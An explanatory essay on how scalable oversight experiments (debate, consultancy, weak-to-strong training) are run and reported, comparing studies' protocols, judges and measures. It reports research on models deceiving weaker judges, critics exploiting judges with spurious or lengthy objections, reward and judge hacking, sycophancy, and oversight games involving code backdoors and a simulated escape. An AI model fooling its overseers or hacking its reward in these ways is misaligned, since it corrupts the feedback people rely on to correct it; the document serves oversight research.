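# Reporting standards for scalable oversight experiments

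## What scalable oversight experiments test, and why their reports are hard to compare

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor give accurate feedback to a stronger AI system. Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the outputs they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, or whether it is safe to run. A rater in that position rewards whatever looks right, which trains the model to produce convincing outputs whether or not they are correct.

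A scalable oversight experiment tests whether the weaker party, called the judge, decides correctly more often with a proposed remedy than without it. The judge may be a human or a model. The remedy might be a debate, in which two advocates argue against each other before the judge, usually for opposing answers.

### Sandwiching

If nobody can check the stronger system's answers, nobody can tell whether the judge's verdicts on them are right. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a way around this: choose a task on which an existing model's ability is sandwiched between that of two groups of people, then look for a procedure that lets the less capable group get results as good as the more capable group would. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, with software engineers as the reference, or people who barely know French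 might supervise a translation model.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model, without help from experts, until they believe it performs well. The experts then mark the result. The outer loop repeats this with better oversight methods. The aim is to find a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because there will be no experts to do the marking in the case people worry about.

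For their own first experiment they relaxed the design twice. The participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an existing answer key stood in for the experts. One of the two tasks used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. Participants had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, which turned competent readers into weak supervisors. (With the model's help they beat both the model alone and their own unaided scores.)

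Every experiment described below still relies on an answer key, so its tasks need an unambiguous right answer. But the cases that motivated Cotra, such as good health advice, mostly don't have one.

Experimenters can put the judge at a disadvantage in two ways. With an information gap, the stronger party sees material that the judge cannot, such as a source text. With a capability gap, both see the same material, but the judge is worse at the task. A time limit like Bowman's falls between the two.

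### A debate, a consultancy and a weak-to-strong run

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human players. In each debate, the question is about a science-fiction story from QuALITY and has two possible answers, one of them correct. The two debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot. The judge reads the question and writes down a starting probability for each answer, which is nearly always close to 50%. Both debaters then write opening statements at the same time, each defending a randomly assigned answer in at most 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be verbatim quotation. The software marks genuine quotations, so the judge knows which words come from the story. In each later round, the judge comments or asks questions, the debaters reply in turn, and the judge updates the probabilities and either stops or takes a small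 penalty for another round.

Michael and colleagues scored the judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge continued. A judge who continues twice and stops at 80% on the right answer gets log₂(0.8) − 0.10, or about −0.42; a perfect score is zero. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability on that debater's own answer, so here the honest debater gets −0.32 and the other gets −2.32. The headline figure, however, is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's final decision matches the ground-truth label (the answer key), which treats 80% and 51% on the right answer the same.

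An assigned consultancy removes one debater. A single consultant, who has read the story, argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge questions the consultant, decides when to stop, and is scored by the same rule as in a debate. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits so that the judge could get as much text per round as in a debate. They meant the set-up to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a single adviser may be deceiving a rater who can't tell. If the judge always believes the consultant, the judge will be right 50% of the time. In an open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it chose, the same judge would be right as often as the consultant, so a report that doesn't specify the type of consultancy omits a fairly important detail.

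Weak-to-strong training involves no argument at all. As Burns and colleagues set it up, the experimenter first fine-tunes a small model on correct labels (that is, gives an already trained model some further training) and has it label a fresh set of examples, errors included. A much larger model then learns from those flawed labels. Finally, a second copy of the large model learns from the correct labels, and its score is the strong ceiling. Nobody plays the judge in real time; the small model's labels do the supervising, and the answer key marks all three models. The usual summary is performance gap recovered (PGR):

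PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

With invented scores of 60% for the small model, 75% for the large model that learned from it and 90% for the ceiling, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. Burns and colleagues warn that the analogy with human supervisors is loose. The text that large models learn from already contains much human-level work, so drawing out human-level skill may be easier than drawing out superhuman skill will be. Future models may also imitate human mistakes much more easily than today's large models imitate the mistakes of small ones.

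### The experiments from 2018 to 2026

*AI safety via debate* (2018) introduced debate as an oversight method. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hypothesized that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge limited to quick computations could, given perfect debaters, settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in many board games. Language models of the day could not hold a debate, so the experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier picked the right digit far more often than it did from random pixels. Because existing systems were mostly weaker than people, the paper also suggested experiments in which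 the debaters know more than the judge instead of thinking better, which is the origin of the information gap.

In the first tests on real text, reading arguments for competing answers did not clearly help judges answer questions. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people wrote one argument for each of two answers, and judges saw both arguments and had 90 seconds with the full story. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), by much the same team later that year, added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes.

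A year later Michael and colleagues got a positive result on questions from the same dataset with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 debating instead. They had changed several things at once. Their judges never saw the story, could ask questions, and could prolong the debate as long as they liked. Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges in the earlier studies learned enough by skimming to ignore the arguments. They may be right, but the published results aren't enough to separate that explanation from the others, and they state explicitly that their accuracies are not comparable with those of the earlier studies.

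In 2024 models took over most of the roles. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden story and found that debate helped both human and model judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, spread the test over nine tasks, most of them with nothing hidden, and there the advantage over a judge working alone was small or absent. (These results, like those with GPT-4 the year before, are records of what researchers did with the models of the time; they say little about current ones.)

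### Prompting models and training them

Almost all of this work is inference-only, meaning that experimenters prompt models to play the roles and never train them on the judge's decisions. Irving and colleagues' theoretical argument, however, is that honesty wins once both sides have trained against each other until neither can improve, and prompted models have had no such training. Kenton and colleagues therefore described their 2024 measurements as a proxy for the value of debate as a training signal. Khan and colleagues imitated some of the pressure of training, without changing the debater, by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive.

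In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that experiments so far had shown supervisors reaching higher accuracy, whereas the goal is to train models that are more accurate.

Earlier experiments trained debaters on QuALITY questions with two answers. Those from 2026 look more like the way developers train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which stayed fixed throughout training, was the judge and voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25, before any penalties for format or length. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

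They were looking for reward hacking, in which a trained model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. When they trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems fell. An inference-only experiment with the same judge and starting model would have measured the solver only once, before its reward and accuracy diverged.

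The judge stayed reliable much longer with the critic. Yet in a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, also on mathematics with a weaker judge, the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the easier problems Wells and colleagues used and the short limit they set on the model's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues also report that their own critic began exploiting the judge until they capped the length of its critiques. A reader who knew only that both teams "trained debaters with a weaker judge" could not tell why their results might differ.

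### Where the comparison breaks down

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal declined to resolve the conflict between Khan's gains and Kenton's weak results from 2024, because "protocol, task, and judge differences across that literature make a direct comparison difficult". Their own inference-only experiment adds another variant, in which a proposer offers a solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic, who is free to agree, comments on it.

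The table sets out how far apart the main debate experiments are.

| Study | What the judge sees | Who judges | Who argues | Main comparison | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Arguments, plus the story for 90 seconds | People | People, one argument each | Same judging task without arguments | Accuracy |
| Michael and colleagues | Arguments and quotations | People | People or GPT-4 | Assigned consultancy | Accuracy |
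| Khan and colleagues | Arguments and quotations | People and models | Prompted models | Assigned consultancy; judge alone | Accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Quotations on some tasks, the full question on others | Models, equal or weaker | Prompted models | Consultancy, assigned and open; judge alone | Accuracy |
| Elasky and colleagues | The full problem and a proposed solution | Weaker models | Prompted proposer and critic | Open consultancy | Macro-F1, which weights right and wrong solutions equally |
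| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | The full problem and a proposed solution | One weaker model | Trained solver and critic | Training without a critic | Solver's accuracy and judge's reliability during training |

No two rows match, and I would not expect them to: researchers change a design because they want to learn something new.

Reports become hard to compare when they omit part of the experimental setup or describe it with a term that means something else in another report. In Kenton et al. (2024), "direct QA" means the judge answering alone, which is the baseline that debate has to beat. Elasky and colleagues use the same term for having a model solve the whole problem from scratch to gauge the problem's difficulty.

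### What a reporting guideline is

Clinical trials had a similar problem, and one response was the reporting guideline, a list of the minimum information that a study report should contain. The best known is CONSORT, for randomised trials. Reporting guidelines are easily confused with quality standards and benchmarks. A reporting guideline would have researchers state whether the judge could see the story, and for how long. A quality standard would set how the study is run, for instance by requiring that the judge never see the story. A benchmark would supply the stories, the questions and a scoring rule. A badly designed experiment can therefore satisfy a reporting guideline in full if its report describes the design accurately.

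No reporting guideline written for scalable oversight experiments appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest is probably Michael and colleagues' list of recommendations for future debate experiments, which are to let judges give probabilities and question the debaters, leave the length open, use free text, and admit more kinds of evidence. But this is advice on design, so it is closer to a quality standard than to a reporting guideline. A researcher with good reasons to fix the number of rounds would not learn from it what to report.

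Individual teams have found partial remedies. Kenton and colleagues reused Khan's set-ups and prompts where they could for their 2024 experiments and described the departures in an appendix, so readers can trace what changed between the two studies. This does not help readers compare either study with Parrish's.

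## Describing the task, the gap between judge and model, and the protocol

Parrish, Michael, Khan and Kenton all drew questions from QuALITY, but a second team could not work out from the dataset's name alone what their judges had to do. Crowdworkers read a whole story and then wrote questions about it, each with four possible answers. Other crowdworkers answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the story. They also recorded whether each question had a clear answer, how much of the story a reader needed, and which wrong answer was most tempting.

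Khan and colleagues used these ratings to choose their questions. They took only science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that judges would be unlikely to know the plots. They kept a question if every reader with unlimited time chose the official answer and found the question unambiguous, and fewer than half of the hurried readers got it right. Of the four answers, they kept the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The stories hidden from the judge have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

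These choices affect the accuracy figures. A tempting wrong answer gives the dishonest debater a plausible case to argue. When Kenton and colleagues converted other multiple-choice datasets in 2024, they generally paired the right answer with a random wrong one, which is often easier to dismiss. Judges can also sometimes beat chance without seeing the story. In Khan's experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, while the model judge was right 48% of the time. Human judges reached 88% with debate, a gain of 28 points. A reader who assumed that a blind judge scores 50% would calculate a gain of 38.

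### The quality of the answer key

Wrong labels lower the score of a judge who is right. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels on two-answer questions are wrong, and that the judge's own mistakes have nothing to do with which ones. If the judge picks the truly right answer with probability *a*, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%. A judge who is actually right 80% of the time scores 77%, and one who is right 70% of the time scores 68%, so a true difference of ten points appears as nine. In practice, labelling mistakes and the judge's mistakes are probably related, because an ambiguous question is hard for both the labeller and the judge.

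Khan's GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story. The missing 7.5 points include both label errors and the model's misreadings, so the score doesn't measure the ceiling set by the labels. Misreadings probably account for most of the gap, because every unhurried human reader had agreed with the answer key on these questions. To estimate label error separately, people need to recheck the questions.

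In 2024, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited the ambiguity. The other twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, and in eleven of those the judge made a logical error. Low scores may therefore call for better questions on TruthfulQA and a better judge on PrOntoQA.

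They also left business ethics out of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam covering school and college subjects. Khan and colleagues had told them privately that the business ethics questions lacked clearly right and wrong answers. Anyone who reran Khan's experiment from the paper alone might well have included them.

Elasky and colleagues surveyed the benchmarks available in 2026 and found most of them too easy for current models or noisily labelled. They chose ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual-pattern puzzles in which an answer counts only if it matches a hidden grid exactly, and CodeContests+, a set of programming problems with improved tests. The tests serve as the answer key, so if a faulty program passes weak tests, it is labelled correct and a critic who points out the fault is marked wrong. The researchers sampled 1,000 programming problems and kept 976 after removing those that timed out.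 A report should give both numbers and the reason for the difference, since the excluded problems may be the hard ones.

The task description also has to define "correct". In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to decide only whether the solver's final answer was right. If the solver reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, the judge should therefore rule against a critic who points out a real flaw. Kenton and colleagues note that this makes the judge's job harder, because a judge who has seen a flaw may still need to solve the whole problem to find out whether the answer is right.

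### Information, capability and tools

Khan and colleagues could use GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, because the judge's only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the story. An information gap is convenient because the experimenter can use the best available model as judge and it still has to rely on the debaters. But the gap also limits what the experiment can show. The judge did better when debaters could submit only verified quotations than when they submitted quotations and arguments together, and it did worse with arguments alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from getting pieces of the story to the judge, and Kenton and colleagues doubt that a future human supervisor would have such a reliable quotation checker.

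With a capability gap, the judge can ignore the debate and work on the problem directly. Khan and colleagues also tested this setup, with Claude 2 judging debates between copies of GPT-4 on tasks such as MMLU, and found no improvement over Claude 2 answering alone. They suspected that the judge was too weak to weigh the arguments, and recommended trying again. Their result comes from 2023 models. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found gains with much stronger judges that could see everything, which suggests that the recommendation was right.

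A report that names only the dataset can leave the kind of gap between judge and model unclear. For BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, Kenton and colleagues hid the article from the judge, but they note that models probably know many of the facts already, so this may not be much of a handicap. They also ran GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in two forms: one where debaters and judge saw the same question, and one where only the debaters also saw an expert's explanation of the right answer. This changes the gap while keeping the questions fixed, which few other comparisons in this literature do.

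In a tool gap, one party can run code, search the web or use a calculator and the other cannot. Kenton and colleagues listed it as future work in 2024, and no published experiment seems to have isolated it since. Every report should still list the tools each party had, because a judge who can run a program on test inputs has a very different job from one who can only read it. The prompts that Kenton and colleagues published in 2026 specify this for the critic, who has no search, no calculator and no way to execute code.

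### Both parties' scores on their own

"A weaker judge" could mean a judge that is slightly worse at the task or one that can hardly do it. The simplest way to make this clear is to test both models alone on the task and report both scores. Elasky and colleagues did this for all five of their pairings. The table shows the models' solo scores and the improvement with a critic over open consultancy, in points of macro-F1.

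| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Difference | Effect of adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | +14.0 |
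| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | +15.7 |

The top two rows have almost the same difference in solo scores, but the critic helped a great deal in one and hardly at all in the other. The judge's own score doesn't determine how much the critic helps either, since Gemini 3 Flash solved the fewest problems of any judge and was among those that gained most.

Elasky and colleagues think this is because a judge has to recognise a wrong solution, which is a different skill from producing a right one. So they also measured how well the critic told right solutions from wrong ones, and how well the judge did so from the solution alone. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better at this than the judge, and had no effect in the two where they were about equal. In those two pairings, the judge also became much less likely to check the solution after a critic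 had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) acknowledge that this explanation rests on five pairings, and they have since changed it. In the June 2026 rewrite of their accompanying post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they say that debate helps when the judge's capability is above a threshold, whereas in the paper they explain the result by the gap between critic and judge. Because the solo solving scores and the sorting scores are both published, other teams can test either explanation on their own pairings.

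A single number for the gap between judge and model would be more convenient, but readers can learn little from it unless they also know the task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap as a difference in Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They then fitted curves for how well models with different ratings did in four oversight games, one of them a debate. From these curves they calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points, if necessary through a chain of models each overseeing a somewhat stronger one. The calculated success rate was 51.7% for debate, but 10.0% for spotting a backdoor hidden in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt.

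Their curves also show why the difference can't replace the two scores. Below some level of general ability a model can't play the game at all, and above some higher level extra ability brings no further benefit. Two models 400 points apart may play equally badly if both are below the lower level, or equally well if both are above the upper one. (Chatbot Arena has its own problems as a yardstick. Engels and colleagues suspect that its ratings partly reflect what people like in a chatbot.)

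When an experiment involves training, the gap between judge and model changes during the run. Kenton and colleagues describe their 2026 judge as the weaker model, but it started level with the solver or slightly ahead. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself, and the solver started just below that. The solver soon overtook the judge, peaking at 72.6% when trained without a critic and 74.7% when trained with one. The experiment therefore began by testing supervision by an equal and only later tested supervision by a weaker judge. Readers can see this only because the report gives both the judge's solo score and the solver's accuracy over time.

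### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Solo scores also show whether the task leaves room for improvement. A task is saturated when the model already gets nearly everything right. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection to the easier problems in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. They argue that the starting model had nearly mastered the MATH dataset before training began, and that the judge's verdicts on it were also nearly as good as they could be. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, which lowered its performance enough to leave room for improvement.

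If that's right, it affects how to read both of Wells's findings. Accuracy may rise under such a limit partly because the model learns to fit its reasoning into 768 tokens. And where the judge makes few mistakes, a critic has few real errors to point out, so misleading the judge may be the main way left to increase its reward. But this argument comes from a team with a competing result, and nobody has rerun Wells's experiment on harder problems to check it. Kenton's own problems are proprietary, so outsiders can test them for saturation only through the published scores. Those scores leave some room for improvement, since training on the correct answers took the solver to 77.3%.

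Tasks can also be too hard. Khan and colleagues tried GPQA when GPT-4 scored below 40% on it, and found, anecdotally, that the debaters didn't know enough to build a persuasive case. A null result on such a task isn't evidence about debate between competent debaters. In either case, the reader needs the solo scores and, if the experimenters deliberately handicapped a model, its scores with and without the handicap.

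### Whether the gap or the judge matters more

A judge might be easy to fool because the model in training is much more capable than the judge, or because the judge is poor at judging. Wang (October 2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems, using twelve pairings with eight judge models. The judge saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer. A fairly strong judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

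To separate the explanations, Wang compared setups in pairs chosen in advance. In the first pair, one setup had a 3-billion-parameter judge supervising the 0.5-billion model, about a sixfold gap, and the other had a 7-billion judge supervising the 1.5-billion model, about a fivefold gap. If the relative gap determined how soon a judge was fooled, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion one. Instead, the trained model fooled it after roughly 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion judge. The second pair's results were in the same direction.

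Better judges also tended to be fooled less in the end. Wang measured a judge's skill as AUC, the probability that it scores a random right solution above a random wrong one. The rank correlation between AUC and the share of wrong answers that the judge eventually accepted was −0.69, on a scale from −1 to 1. But twelve combinations were too few to formally separate AUC from the gap between judge and model. In eleven of them the judge was at least as large as the model in training, and in the twelfth a smaller judge was about as good at the problems as the model. The study therefore hardly tests Kenton and colleagues' claim that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the trained model.

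The gap between judge and model was a poor substitute for a description of the judge, and so was the judge's size. Judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families ended up between 37% and 85% fooled, on a scale where 0% is the judge's initial error rate and 100% means it accepts every wrong answer. A report should therefore give the judge's accuracy at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training, as well as its name and size.

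### What a second team needs to rerun the protocol

Kenton and colleagues based their 2024 debates on those of Khan and colleagues, so the two studies are about as similar as independent studies in this field get. The table compares their main settings for model judges.

| Setting | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Debater model | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Rounds | 3 | 3 |
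| Turns | Simultaneous | Simultaneous, with sequential as a variant |
| Words per debater turn | 70 to 150, enforced | At most 150, by instruction |
| Words per consultant turn | 140 to 300, enforced | At most 150, by instruction |
| Choosing among drafts in debate | Best of 16, each rated against a dummy opponent | Best of 4, compared with one another |
| Quotations | Software marks exact matches | Software marks exact matches |
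| Answer order | Same debate judged in both orders | Mostly both orders, with a new debate for each |
| Judge's sampling temperature (randomness) | 0 | Model default |

A team repeating the experiment needs all of these, plus the full prompts and the exact model versions. Even the exact version doesn't always fully specify the judge. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as two different judges. The standard judge could reason at length before deciding. For the weakened judge, they switched off the hidden reasoning and limited the visible response to fewer than fifty words. Training corrupted the weakened judge's verdicts much faster. The report includes its prompts in full, but the training problems and the learning algorithm are proprietary, so another team could reproduce the game but not the training run.

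Some of these settings seem to matter little, at least for prompted models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) cut the debates from three rounds to one, let one debater see the other's argument before replying, and reduced the drafts from four to one. None of these changes significantly or substantially affected the judge's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues likewise found no measurable benefit from adding rebuttals to the critic's opening statement.

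I would still not leave these settings out of a report.

The effect of extra rounds and rebuttals depends on the judge, and a null result with one judge doesn't carry over to another. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged equally well after more rounds, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got clearly worse after the second. In the 2026 training study, a rebuttal from the solver didn't help with the standard judge. With the weakened judge, it kept the verdicts reliable for longer and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to its level with the standard judge.

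The null result for drafts is complicated by a different problem, because "best of N" referred to two procedures. Khan and colleagues had a model rate each draft against a dummy opponent who says only that the other side is wrong, and the gains were largest when the rating model was the same as the judge. Kenton and colleagues had the debater model compare the drafts directly. Judges were more accurate with Khan's more persuasive debaters but not with Kenton's extra drafts. These results don't contradict each other, because the selection method, the models and the number of drafts all differed.

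The choice of prompts can change the results. Elasky and colleagues ran their larger Qwen pairing with two sets of prompts, and the advantage of debate was 14.0 points with the main set and 7.3 with a simpler one. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant's prompt, the consultant conceded (admitted that its assigned answer was wrong) on another 3% of the questions. Concessions can make a debate protocol look better than it is. If the dishonest debater conceded every time, the judge would score 100% and we would learn nothing about harder cases. So a report should include the concession rate along with the prompts.

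Training can erase the effect of different instructions. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest case against every solution. By the end of training, both kinds attacked the solution and nitpicked, because they were rewarded for it. For a training study, the reward rule is therefore at least as important to report as the wording of the prompt.

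### Word limits

Model judges tend to favour longer arguments. Khan and colleagues noticed this when they had a second model criticise each argument and the debater revise it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also longer, so it was unclear whether the changes in content or the added length explained the wins. In a small tournament, debaters with targets of 200 or 300 words then beat those with a target of 100. Khan and colleagues subsequently rejected arguments outside a fixed length range and generated new ones.

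A limit per turn also determines how much the judge reads in total. Over three rounds, Khan's two debaters could write up to 900 words between them, as could a single consultant, who had 300 words per turn. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave debaters and consultants alike 150 words per turn, so their debates could reach 900 words but their consultancies only 450, not counting the judge's questions. Some of the advantage they found for debate over consultancy could in principle come from the extra text. Their appendix lists the word limits, so a careful reader can at least notice the problem.

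In training, the length limit can decide whether the experiment works. In preliminary runs, before Kenton and colleagues capped the critic's length, the critic soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. They then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess, and training became stable at all three. At 150 words the critic still used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. They conclude that players trained by debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them.

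The limit has a cost, since a critic with 100 words may not have room to explain a subtle error. Both the number and the means of enforcement belong in the report: an instruction in the prompt, a penalty on the reward and outright rejection put different pressure on a model. Actual lengths are worth adding as well, because models often miss their targets. (Even careful reports slip here. Khan's main description gives the minimum for a debater as 70 words, and a figure caption gives it as 60.)

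### The order of the answers

Many model judges have a position bias, a tendency to prefer the first answer or the second regardless of content. For their main model-judge results, Khan and colleagues guarded against this by having the judge decide each debate twice, with the order swapped. They also had a cheaper setting that used only one order. Kenton and colleagues learned by private communication that the correct answer always came first in this setting, and reported this in a footnote to their own paper.

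Suppose a judge can tell the right answer on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest. It picks the first answer in 80% of its guesses after a debate and in 60% of its guesses without one. These numbers are invented, but Kenton and colleagues found that position bias was often stronger in debate than in other protocols.

| | Right answer always first | Right answer always second | Order randomised |
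|---|---|---|---|
| After a debate | 88% | 52% | 70% |
| Answering directly | 76% | 64% | 70% |

This judge has learned nothing from the debate, and the two scores are equal when the answer order is random. Debate appears to add 12 points if the right answer is always first and to subtract 12 if it is always second. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% if the right answer were always first. Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Base had such a strong bias that it always predicted the first option.

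None of this undermines Khan's headline figures, since those came from both orders, and the human judges saw the answers in random order. But it matters to anyone reusing or comparing the single-order runs, and it changes how to read another result. Kenton and colleagues found that judging in both orders gave the same average accuracy as judging in one, with slightly less variance, and concluded that one order is enough. Their single order was random, though, so someone who read only that "swapping the answer order has little effect" could always put the right answer first to save money, and get the 88% in the table.

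## Choosing and naming the comparison condition

Human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a session with a single consultant, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Debate therefore improved their accuracy by 10 points over consultancy and by 28 over answering alone. The model judge scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same conditions, so its improvements were 22 and 28 points. Debate helped people and the model equally when compared with answering alone, but it helped the model more than twice as much when compared with consultancy.

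This is probably because the model agreed with almost anything a consultant told it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the most persuasive of these consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that agrees this often can score little better than 50% with an assigned consultant, so the 22-point gain partly reflects how readily the model agreed with consultants when there was no debate.

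The table defines the comparison conditions in use.

| Condition | What the judge gets | What a comparison with debate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, source hidden | The question and the possible answers | Whether debate adds to what the judge knows or can guess |
| Direct answering, source shown | The same, plus the source text | How close debate comes to full information |
| Assigned consultancy | One adviser, who defends a randomly assigned answer and usually takes questions | Whether an opponent helps when the adviser is wrong half the time |
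| One-sided persuasion | One adviser's case for one answer, with no questions | The same, without the effect of the judge's questions |
| Open consultancy | One adviser, who defends the answer it chose | Whether an opponent helps when the adviser is as accurate as it can be |
| Double consultancy | Two advisers for opposite answers, who never see each other's arguments | Whether it helps that the two sides can reply to each other |
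| Opening statements only | The first statements, without rebuttals | Whether later rounds help |
| AI-feedback training | The trained model's answer, which the judge scores without a critic's help | Whether a critic improves training |
| Training on verified answers | Nothing, since the answer key replaces the judge | How much there was to gain from better supervision |

### The judge alone

Khan and colleagues call direct answering with the source hidden the "naive judge", and Kenton and colleagues call it "QA without article". When the source is shown, they call it "expert judge" and "QA with article", respectively.

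Even this simple baseline can differ from the debates in ways that the headline figures don't show. Khan and colleagues ran it with people in January 2024, after the main test had begun. They used 24 new questions instead of the original 47, because a person who has already judged a question can't judge it again as if for the first time. The 28-point gain therefore compares scores on different questions. This probably matters little here, because accuracy after a debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all the batches of questions they tried with GPT-4 debaters. They never tested people who could read the story, and instead took the 89% figure for that condition from the dataset's creators.

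When the story is hidden from the judge, a judge working alone is easy to outperform. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that this judge has less information than one who has read a debate, so the comparison mixes the value of the debate with the value of the extra text. Khan and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline according to whether the gap is in information or capability. For an information gap, they would compare debate with consultancy, where the judge also receives quotations. For a capability gap, they would compare debate with the judge's own score when it has worked examples or room to reason step by step.

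The nine tasks of Kenton and colleagues show how much depends on this choice. Debate gave higher accuracy than assigned consultancy on all nine. Against direct answering, the results depended on the judge and on whether the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. (All the debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and all the models date from 2024 or before.)

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, text tasks with nothing hidden |
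|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the two middle rows. They think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and when nothing was hidden, Gemini Pro 1.5 had no disadvantage for debate to offset. That leaves debate with a small benefit or none on the tasks without an article. All the judges, including Gemma, did better when they could read the article themselves than with any form of debate or consultancy. If the team had compared debate only with assigned consultancy, they would have reported success on all nine tasks.

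One reason direct answering might be hard to beat is that developers train and test models on answering questions, while models probably see few debates to judge. Some training in judging might therefore change the result.

### Why consultants defend the wrong answer half the time

Assigned consultancy represents the worst case of RLHF by deliberately including deception that ordinary training might produce by accident. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is an early sign of this. Assigning the consultant the right or wrong answer with equal probability also gives the judge the same starting point as in a debate, where either answer is equally likely to be right. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time.

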